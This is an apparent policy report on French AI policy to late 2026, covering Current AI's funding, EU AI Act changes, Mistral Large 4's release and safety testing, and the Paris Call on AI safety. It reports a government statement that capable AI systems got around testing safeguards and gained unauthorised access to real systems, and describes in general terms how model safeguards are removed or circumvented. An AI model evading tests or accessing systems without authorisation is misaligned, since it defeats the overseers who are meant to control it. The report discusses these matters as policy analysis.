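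Little of the summit's money went to openness. The government chose 35 projects for the occasion from more than 100 applications and awarded them a little over €1 million in prizes in total. The French government's *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025) lists among the results an "Open Weight Definition" by the Open Source Alliance, meant to set rules for how open a model is, and a new safety ranking of AI systems. Most of the other projects were about subjects such as liver disease, flood warnings and locusts.

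## Current AI: what it funds and what it does not

France and its partners launched Current AI on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. It is a funding partnership for public-interest AI, meaning data, tools and models that people can share and that do not have to earn a profit. The founders announced $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That would average $500 million a year, close to the €500 million a year that France's AI Commission proposed in 2024 for an international fund with a similar purpose.

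The founders' press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (MacArthur Foundation, 2025), lists three aims. The first two are to widen access to datasets in fields such as health, education and the media, and to support open standards and tools. The third is to make AI more accountable through audits, public engagement and measurements of its social and environmental effects. Current AI can pursue all three without training a large open model.

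### Where the $400 million comes from

"Endowment" is probably the wrong word for Current AI's $400 million, although *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public* (Kahn, 2025) calls it an "initial endowment". *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "total commitments", which are promises to pay, whereas an endowment is usually capital that a foundation invests to fund its work from the returns. At a 5 percent return, $400 million would pay for $20 million in grants a year indefinitely. If Current AI spent the capital over five years instead, it would have $80 million a year.

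Stanciuc puts the French government's contribution at €100 million (about $103 million at the time of the launch), or about 26 percent of the total. The press release names six other "core partners": Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network. It does not give their individual shares. Stanciuc lists DeepMind as a backer instead of Google, but this is probably the same contribution, since DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.

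Sources disagree about which governments take part. The press release lists nine "country partners": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Kahn also counts France and eight others. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the number as nine but names ten, adding India. The press release is the better guide to the original members, although India's public language-technology programme later worked with Current AI on a project.

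It is also unclear whether the other eight governments promised any money. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* reports that funding would come from governments including Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. But the press release lists France as the only government among the core partners. The other governments "committed to supporting the partnership", which could mean only political support.

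Stanciuc writes that France "seeded" Current AI with the €100 million but does not say how much the government had transferred. The amounts promised and paid can differ widely, as they did for France's AI strategy budget.

Current AI seems to have raised little since its launch. It said in July 2025 that it was backed by "over $400 million", and Stanciuc reported about the same total a year later. If the five years began at the launch, Current AI still had to raise about $2.1 billion in the 43 months after July 2026, or nearly $50 million a month.

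### Who runs it

Martin Tisné founded Current AI while he was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit and chief executive of the AI Collaborative, which would both fund the new organisation. Holding all three roles probably helped him assemble the partnership in time for the summit, but it left France with little distance from the organisation it was funding.

In posts on social media, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and a search for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir, who had run Mozilla's AI strategy, took the job.

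Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, describes Current AI as a non-profit, Kahn calls it a foundation, and the founders preferred "partnership". All three can be true, since a non-profit foundation can manage a partnership's money, but they don't show who approves the grants. The press release lists partners, supporters and "champions" but does not identify which of them have a vote. France pays for about a quarter of the budget, and its formal influence could range from none to a veto.

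### Projects to late 2026

Current AI was only beginning to spend its money in July 2026, according to Stanciuc. The grants directory Granted AI lists ten programme areas: languages, health, the climate, children, public-interest media, data for science, records of where data comes from, audits, trust and safety, and public participation.

Current AI can offer organisations money, computing power, technical help and staff training. But it publishes no regular calls for applications and no grant sizes, and Granted AI advises applicants to contact Current AI directly. It is therefore hard to tell what Current AI has funded, or for how much.

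One Current AI project has produced a small device that runs AI models without an internet connection, built with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme. According to Rest of World, a senior manager at Bhashini said that the system lost no accuracy by running offline on limited hardware. Bhashini helped build the device, so an outside test would be useful. The two organisations plan to publish the full designs, and a Current AI engineer hoped that people would write their own applications and load "any number of models" onto the device.

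At the start of July 2026, Current AI published the Gap Map, a catalogue of open-source AI. According to Willison, the first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations in detail:

| Type of product | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools and libraries | 266 | 63% |
| Models | 85 | 20% |
| Datasets | 50 | 12% |
| Hardware projects | 20 | 5% |

Another 24,400 items are on the map without a category or a score, so Current AI had examined less than 2 percent of what it had found. It released the underlying data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse them. The map is meant to show what is missing so that developers can agree on what to build next. Current AI says in a text reproduced by The Living Library that it deliberately did not compare open AI with closed AI. That is an odd choice for an organisation that wants to offer an alternative to closed AI, because a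 funder would want to know where the alternative is weakest.

Current AI has also worked with governments. It extended its partnership with Morocco in July 2025 at a national AI conference in Rabat. In France, it is a partner in the third phase of "Pionniers de l'IA" (AI pioneers), a scheme supported by the state's investment plan, France 2030. The French government includes this phase among its AI projects for Africa and describes Current AI's priorities as social impact and access for developing countries.

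### Why small models and data are not a frontier model

Bdeir calls the goal a "public option" for AI and compares it to the World Wide Web, which anyone can use for free. The web is a set of shared standards on which other people build, and Current AI's projects are closer to that than to a public rival to ChatGPT.

Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public-interest AI is data rather than computing power. Governments hold records that could help researchers study cancer, for example, but outsiders can't easily use them. He also wanted to support smaller models made for specific tasks, because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias. In the press release, Macron more broadly promised access to "data, infrastructures and computing power".

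Whether Tisné is right depends on the kind of AI being built. More computing power cannot make up for hospital records that a researcher isn't allowed to see. For large general-purpose models, France's AI Commission had the opposite priority and wanted far more money for computing power than for access to cultural data.

Current AI could not afford to compete at the frontier. If it spent its $400 million over five years, it would have $80 million a year. Training the 2023 model GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million or more, so one similar run would use about a year's budget and leave almost nothing for salaries, failed experiments or serving users.

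A public body can still train a respectable general-purpose model. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the example is Switzerland, where a public consortium used public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The larger version of this model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters, and the consortium trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

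Switzerland is one of Current AI's country partners, but it built Apertus as a national project. Training the model took less computation than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk.

Companies already publish much stronger models than this. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. It also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information on training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Current AI's emphasis on data makes sense because private developers, for now, supply plenty of open weights but very little open data.

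### Whether Current AI needs models to stay open

"For now" matters because Current AI cannot make companies continue to publish. A government might forbid the open release of the most capable models, or developers might stop publishing any new weights at all. These are the likely effects on Current AI's work:

| | No new open frontier models | No new open models of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Little change | Mainly developers of closed models would benefit |
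| Tools for running and adapting models | Still useful for smaller models | Useful only for older models |
| Offline device | Little change at first | Users would have to rely on older models |
| Audits | Auditors would need the developer's cooperation for the strongest models | They would need it for every new model |

The offline device depends most directly on published weights, because it cannot send requests to a company's servers. Its hardware is too limited to hold a model with a trillion parameters, but diagnosing a sick plant does not require a frontier model. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants help in her own language. Mozilla describes a similar tool that already works in East Africa, where farmers can diagnose a cassava leaf without a phone signal, using a model small enough to fit on the phone.

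Open large models still help small ones indirectly, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. DeepSeek did this for the small models it released alongside its large R1 in January 2025. If nobody published large models, independent developers would have fewer good models whose outputs they could use for training. The companies that own the large models could still publish small versions, as Google does with Gemma while keeping Gemini closed, but those companies would then decide which small models the public gets.

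France could accept a limit on open frontier models and still fund nearly everything Current AI does. Its support for the partnership is therefore weak evidence that it would oppose such a limit. A rule that made small models expensive to publish would hurt Current AI much more.

### Size, corporate funders and the slow start

Current AI, a public alternative with $400 million in initial funding, looks very small next to private investment in AI. The private investment that Macron announced at the summit, €109 billion, was roughly 280 times as much. Mistral's September 2026 funding round alone raised more than seven times what Current AI's backers had pledged.

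But most of that private money pays for data centres and large models, which Current AI does not build. Current AI is large compared with other spending on public data. The French share alone is nearly three times what the AI Commission wanted to spend on access to cultural data. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that it was important for the new body to have a budget from the start. The fund's small size relative to private spending is a problem only if people expect it to replace the big companies' models.

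The corporate funders are harder to defend. Current AI says it wants an alternative to private AI, yet Google and Salesforce help fund it. Bdeir, quoted by Stanciuc, answers, "They're not investors, they're funders", meaning that they do not expect a financial return from Current AI. But Google can benefit in other ways. If Current AI pays for a good open dataset in an African language, Google can use it to train Gemini and keep the resulting model closed.

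A licence can prevent some of this. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them, though this means the data are no longer open to everyone. Whether an answer comes from Google may not matter much if Current AI's aim is for a farmer to get one in her language, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to make countries less dependent on Google.

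French companies also stand to gain from public data. The heads of Mistral, Hugging Face, Kyutai and Pleias all endorsed Current AI, and Macron said it would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". These interests are a good reason to publish the grants, though they do not make the projects bad. As long as Current AI chooses its partners through direct contact, outsiders can't easily check whether its funders and supporters influence the choice.

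OpenAI, Google and others also backed ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a separate project launched at the summit to develop free child-safety tools for online services. It started with $27 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Current AI has been slow by the standards of its field, although its founders presented the matter as urgent. At the launch, Tisné said there was a "critical window" to shape AI and that it would work "only if we act now". Current AI took five months to start looking for a permanent chief executive and was only beginning to spend after seventeen months. A new funder needs time to hire people and choose projects, and a good dataset stays useful for years, whereas a model trained in early 2025 would have been out of date by the summer of 2026.

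## After the summit: lighter EU rules and public money for open models

Macron had promised at the Paris summit to simplify regulation. By the end of 2026 France had won a delay for some of the AI Act's rules, but the duties for general-purpose models had taken effect on schedule. Meanwhile the French state became one of Mistral's customers and joined six other countries in launching a public research laboratory.

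### The code of practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. They published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the law. In 2023, France had proposed using codes instead of legal duties.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already carried over the Act's exemption for open models, which covers transparency but not copyright. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They have to consider what software others may build around the model and how much computing power will be available when it runs, because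 both affect how well the safeguards work. If the model is downloadable, its users control both, so the developer has to guess.

GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, lists the precautions suggested for such models: staged access, vetted users, access only through an API, monitoring for misuse, and restrictions on publishing the weights. A developer of open models can stage access and vet users before release, but restricting the weights would mean giving up open release for that model. The code does not generally require this. But a developer that signs it promises not to go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the model's safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by further training. If the developer can't achieve that for a dangerous model, it can't publish the weights.

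Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign the code of practice. A week earlier, Arthur Mensch and the heads of more than forty other European companies had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. Signing was consistent with that request, since a company can want a law postponed and still prefer to know how to comply with it. The code's safety chapter also placed little burden on Mistral in July 2025, when it was doubtful whether any of its models had reached the threshold for systemic risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Meta, then the largest Western publisher of open weights, refused.

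Mistral thereby accepted, at least on paper, that some models should not be open. Its government has never said this so clearly.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses. The same week, the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

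Negotiators agreed on the part about AI on 6 May 2026. It covers AI literacy, conformity assessment (the checks before a product goes on sale), sandboxes for supervised trials, and duties for high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

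The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The sixteen-month delay is four months longer than France and Germany had asked for.

The omnibus did not change the main duties for general-purpose models, the exemption for open models or the compute threshold. It gives more time to a company that builds a hiring tool on a Mistral model, but not to Mistral. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that enforcement against model developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. This is nearly the reverse of what France wanted in 2023, since the EU can now enforce its rules on models but has postponed many of its rules on uses,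 partly at France's request.

Two of the changes are relevant to open models. The omnibus bans "nudifying" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. People can make such images with downloaded image models, so the ban matters to anyone who offers a product built on one. Its effect on developers who publish general image models that others then adapt is less clear. The regulation also clarifies enforcement roles. The Commission had proposed that the AI Office supervise AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as Mistral's chatbot.

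Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels has only gained time. Mistral did not get the extra time. For high-risk uses, Raposo's judgment seems right, because the duties will return in December 2027 in much the same form.

### The state as customer and investor

On the eve of the Paris summit, Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. Le Chat is a service that runs on Mistral's servers. Macron was promoting a French company, and his endorsement had little to do with whether Mistral published its model weights.

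Public bodies followed. France Travail, the public employment agency, announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2025. In November, France and Germany announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI in public administration. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral also works with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software.

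Armies have more reason than most public bodies to run a model on their own machines, but Mistral can install closed models there too. An army might prefer a closed model, since its opponents can study published weights as closely as the army can.

The state also invests through Bpifrance, which holds a stake in Mistral and joined Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX in a project for a large data-centre campus near Paris, announced in May 2025. In June 2026, Prime Minister Lecornu announced €655 million in public money for AI, equal to about 60 percent of the €1.1 billion that the government budgeted for its AI strategy in 2023–2025. Mistral can benefit from such a plan when public bodies buy more French software, but the plan is for AI as a whole, so not all of the money supports Mistral or open models.

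Private investors have given Mistral far more money than the state has. Its funding round of September 2026 alone was more than four times the size of the government's plan. But state support also makes Mistral look safer to customers and investors. Cautious banks and ministries elsewhere in Europe can see that the armed forces have given it a contract, and investors know that France would be reluctant to let the company fail.

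### Mensch's charge against his American rivals

In June 2026 Mensch accused American rivals of using fear of AI to entrench their monopolies. If governments decide that powerful models are too dangerous to publish, Mistral loses the feature that sets it apart, while companies that sell access to closed models can carry on as before.

Anthropic had already answered a similar charge from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, in October 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company was not trying to suppress start-ups, since it had supported a California safety law that exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers the charge reasonably well for start-ups in general, but less well for a growing company that publishes weights, which would lose the exemption once its revenue reached that threshold.

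GGI describes Anthropic as limiting access to its Mythos model in the way the guidance on systemic risk suggests. A company that invented dangers only to hurt its competitors would be unlikely to turn away paying customers. But another precaution on GGI's list, keeping the weights private, requires no change from Anthropic, which already does this. Mensch is right that this precaution is easier for his rivals than for him, but that doesn't make the danger imaginary, since academics with no models to sell have given much the same warnings.

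Mistral has also cited danger in its own marketing. When it launched Large 4 four months later, it warned that attackers were increasingly getting around the safeguards of closed models, and argued that defenders therefore needed a model that would not refuse to help them.

### Mistral Large 4

Large 4 is the largest model Mistral has built. It has roughly one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, on text in more than 160 languages. It reads text and images and writes text. Running the standard version requires eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips, according to documentation cited by Cornelißen.

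Cornelißen reports these as its scores on two benchmarks when the weights were released. The first is an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the second measures code quality.

| | Weights | Intelligence Index v5 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | 59 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 58 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 32 | 19.3% |
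| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Open | 32 | 17.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 26 | 19.7% |

Large 4 narrowly led the open models listed for coding, but scored less than half as high as the best closed models on both measures. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, ranks it tenth of 23 models on the general index and notes that Mistral's claim to beat any open model "developed in the US or Europe" leaves out the strongest ones, which are Chinese. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranks France third in the world on the strength of the model, behind the United States and China, but finds the publicity more spectacular than the technology. Third place is an achievement for a government that wants a European alternative, though Large 4 was well behind the models that cause the most concern about catastrophic misuse.

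The licence's restriction on selling hosting has no minimum revenue, so it applies to a small French hosting company as much as to Amazon. Cornelißen notes that the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 asks for a separate agreement only from groups with more than $20 million in revenue. The restriction weakens the argument from independence because, although a ministry with its own chips can run Large 4 without asking anyone, a town hall without them has to rent the model from Mistral or from a host that Mistral has approved.

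### What Mistral tested before the release

Between the start of the API preview on 6 October and the release of the weights on 29 October, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and unnamed "state authorities" a version of the model with reduced moderation and stronger cyber abilities to test. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had always planned this period of about three weeks. This arrangement resembles the staged access on GGI's list.

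But Mistral kept training the model while others were testing it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, attributes better scores in coding and cyber defence to the three extra weeks of training. On Terminal-Bench, a test of how well a model uses a computer's command line, Large 4 rose from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who tested the model in the first week therefore tested a weaker version than the public received, and their findings about what it could not do may have been out of date by the end of the month.

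Mistral's main published safety result is that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber-related requests from three public test sets. Mistral gives rates of 94 percent for Kimi K3, 87 percent for GLM-5.3 and 51 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Large 4's rate is good for an open model, though the model still let through about one malicious request in thirty. As Maier points out, the result describes only the model with its safeguards intact. A more useful test for an open model would measure how much it helps an attacker after its safeguards are removed.

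Maier reports that Mistral had observed some cyber misuse in live traffic on its own service and was adjusting the safeguards. Those changes will not affect an attacker who keeps an older copy of the model.

The case for releasing Large 4 anyway is that attackers could already download a stronger tool. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 57 and 56 percent on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws. Large 4 scored 51 percent. However, Mistral also reports that the preview scored 82 percent on one test within the index, the highest of any model, in part because leading closed models refuse the task. In that test, a model must reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, and the ability to reproduce flaws is also useful to attackers. The comparison with existing models therefore supports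 the release on the whole, but less strongly than the overall score suggests.

### Whether Large 4 counts as a systemic risk

Neither Mistral nor the Commission is known to have said whether Large 4 belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. Mistral has not published the training compute, but the hardware allows a rough estimate to set against the threshold of 10^25 operations:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

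Franzen reports that the training took roughly two months. He gives 4,000 chips, but Mistral's own figure is 3,800. A chip of this type can carry out about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and sixty days have about 5.18 million seconds:

3,800 × 5.18 million × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations.

That would be the total if the chips ran at full speed. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. The last column below shows how much text each total would imply, using the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

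| Share of peak speed | Training compute | Implied training text |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7 × 10^25 | 25 trillion tokens |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 34 trillion tokens |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50 trillion tokens |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 67 trillion tokens |

Large 4 crosses the threshold if Mistral's chips averaged slightly more than 20 percent of their peak speed. Efficient training runs achieve a higher percentage, which suggests that the model is above the threshold. But 50 trillion tokens would be a very large amount of text, which suggests a lower total. The reinforcement learning during the preview adds to the total. Large 4 is probably above the threshold, though perhaps not by much, and a modest error in the reported training time could change that conclusion.

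If the model is above the threshold, the Act's stricter duties applied to Mistral despite the open weights. Under the code it signed, Mistral would also have had to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. It would not have to publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done more safety work than it has shown. It would help if the Commission published a list of the models it treats as posing a systemic risk, so the public would at least know which duties applied.

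### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as its initiators. EFAI is to be a non-profit research laboratory for projects that take too long for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. On the same day the Élysée published a "Paris call" on industrial competitiveness, separate from the previous month's Paris Call on AI safety.

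EFAI starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and AMD, an American chipmaker. Having an American chip company among its founders is a little awkward for a laboratory devoted to European sovereignty, but Europe has no comparable supplier.

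The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers. One GPU hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour, so this is a large amount:

100 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 chips running day and night.

By the figures above, training Large 4 took about 3,800 GPUs running for 1,440 hours, or 5.5 million GPU hours. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover about eighteen such runs. The real number would be lower, because public supercomputers often have older and slower chips and researchers spend much of their computing power on experiments that fail. Still, the allowance would let EFAI train a large general-purpose model, which Current AI could not afford to do.

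EFAI's founders say they want to go "beyond large language models". This strategy makes some sense because Europe is behind in language models and would need far more than €1 billion to catch up. A different approach might let a new laboratory start on more equal terms. It is also risky, since nobody knows which approach will work, and language models were still improving quickly in 2026.

EFAI's founders say it will practise "open science", which to scientists usually means publishing methods, data and results. That would go further than Mistral does, since Liesenfeld's index lists neither training data nor training code for Large 3. But a laboratory can publish papers and still keep its weights private, and the term does not specify what EFAI would do with a dangerous model. The founders also want EFAI to produce start-ups, whose investors may ask for something that competitors cannot download.

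The AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. EFAI could rely on this exemption while a model stays inside the laboratory, but could hardly do so after publishing the weights for anyone to use. Governments would then have to regulate their own laboratory under rules that France once tried to keep out of the law.

### What the state would lose if Mistral stopped publishing

Mistral has changed its mind about openness several times.

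| Model | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Weights for research and non-commercial use |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open weights, except for companies that sell hosting |

According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, Mistral later published Medium 3.5 as open weights under a modified MIT licence, so it has lately been moving towards openness. But it already gives only vetted partners the version of Large 4 with reduced moderation, which would be the most useful variant to an attacker, even if anyone with the weights can produce something similar.

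The French state kept supporting Mistral throughout. Ministers defended the company when it closed its best model in 2024, and the armed forces signed their agreement with Mistral when it had both open and closed products. The state is a customer that needs models it can run on its own machines, but it is also an investor, through Bpifrance, and needs Mistral to make money. The hosting clause in Large 4's licence shows that full openness and revenue can conflict. Neither interest would suffer much if Mistral sold its best model under contract instead of publishing it.

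The stronger tie is competitive. Large 4 has half the score of the leading American models, so Mistral can sell it as a model that customers control but not as the best one available. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that this control will win business. While Mistral is behind, a ban on publishing models like Large 4 would take away its main advantage, and a French government would have strong reasons to resist. If Mistral caught up, it would have less need to publish and more to lose by giving its best work away. The government's interest in open release might then weaken at about the time French models became capable enough to make the question of releasing them openly urgent.

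## Autumn 2026: France signs calls for testing frontier models and defends open weights

During 2026, Macron began to describe the most advanced models as a security risk. On 9 November he hosted a meeting where governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which supports independent evaluation of frontier models and defends open weights. Seven weeks earlier, another group of governments had published a stricter call for testing, which France did not sign at its launch.

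### Macron's reasons

The change began in the spring. On 1 April, Macron and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said closer cooperation was needed on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In June France hosted the G7 summit at Evian, days after the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He wanted democracies to regulate such systems together. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Macron*, his aim was to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who could threaten digital security or society.

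That is a good reason not to publish the weights of the most capable models, since a developer cannot choose who downloads them. But the American decision also strengthened the case for open weights. European customers had just learned that a foreign government could cut them off from a closed model at short notice. They would not have to ask for continued access to a model they had already downloaded. At Evian, Ursula von der Leyen had to argue that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National (2026).

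### The September call

On 21 September the office of the Finnish president published a joint statement by leaders attending the UN General Assembly. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they called on:

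- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed"

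The leaders did not mention open weights or open source, so their demands apply to both open and closed models. The meaning of "pre-deployment" is less clear for an open model. Mistral deployed Large 4 twice, first through an API and 23 days later as a download, and kept training it in between. Tests that ended before the API launch would have missed any changes from that training.

The leaders also did not say which capabilities should count or what governments should do after meeting. Governments could still agree on restrictions after a closed model crossed a threshold, but with an open model, the meeting would help only if the developer had reported its test results before publishing the weights.

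The Finnish list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc also notes the absence of France, Britain, the United States, China, Japan and India. Germany, which had joined France in 2023 to oppose binding duties for foundation models, did sign.

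Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* said on 23 September that a missing signature should not be taken for opposition, and reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible, had not commented. Two days later, Macron called for an "organisation internationale" for AI while hosting Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). France therefore had no objection in principle to the most ambitious of the three demands, and its own AI Commission had proposed a World AI Organization in 2024. It may have objected to mandatory testing without protection for open models, or preferred to write its own declaration. The September call stayed open for signatures, but France is not known to have signed.

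The UN Security Council also discussed AI risks that week. On 23 September it heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026). Hugging Face distributes most open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed.

### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry to the November meeting. About fifty people took part in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a post quoted in Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Macron wrote that AI brought real risks to collective security. He named three priorities: independent and public evaluation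 of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. The repository would help a small body like France's evaluation institute, INESIA, which could reuse other institutes' tests.

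On responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. The paragraph on what developers must do is much softer and leaves a company room to refuse outside testers. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

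The signatories also dropped the words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment", which were in the September call. This is probably because governments were telling companies what to do in September, while in Paris the companies were making promises and had to agree to the wording. Dropping "pre-deployment" matters more for open models than for closed ones, because if a model is evaluated after release, its developer cannot change the copies people already have.

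The commitments on incidents are also cautious. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and see value in sharing information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early warning signs. But they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments commit more firmly to offering confidential channels to whistleblowers, including company employees.

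Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This could greatly affect open models. If someone strips a published model of its safeguards and causes a disaster, a court might hold only that person liable, or the developer as well. The AI Commission had wanted to protect contributors to open models from liability for what others do with them. The Paris Call left the question open.

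### Safeguard removal and the clause on open weights

Training a model to refuse certain requests mostly changes how it responds and leaves intact what it has learned about chemistry, biology and computer security. Removing the safeguards takes far less computing power than the original training because it only gives the user access to what the model has already learned. Circumventing them means wording a request so that it gets past the refusals, without changing the model.

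In the Paris Call, developers of frontier models acknowledge "the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety.

The sentence does not promise any action. Developers only "acknowledge" here, whereas in the previous sentence they "commit" to disclosures and shutdown mechanisms. The signatories also do not define a frontier model. Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as high as the best closed models on a general index, so Mistral could argue that the clause does not yet apply to it.

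A developer that took the clause seriously could still do several things before publishing:

- leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for the safeguards to hide
- make the safeguards harder to remove
- let testers remove the safeguards and measure how much the altered model would help an attacker
- delay publication or keep the weights private

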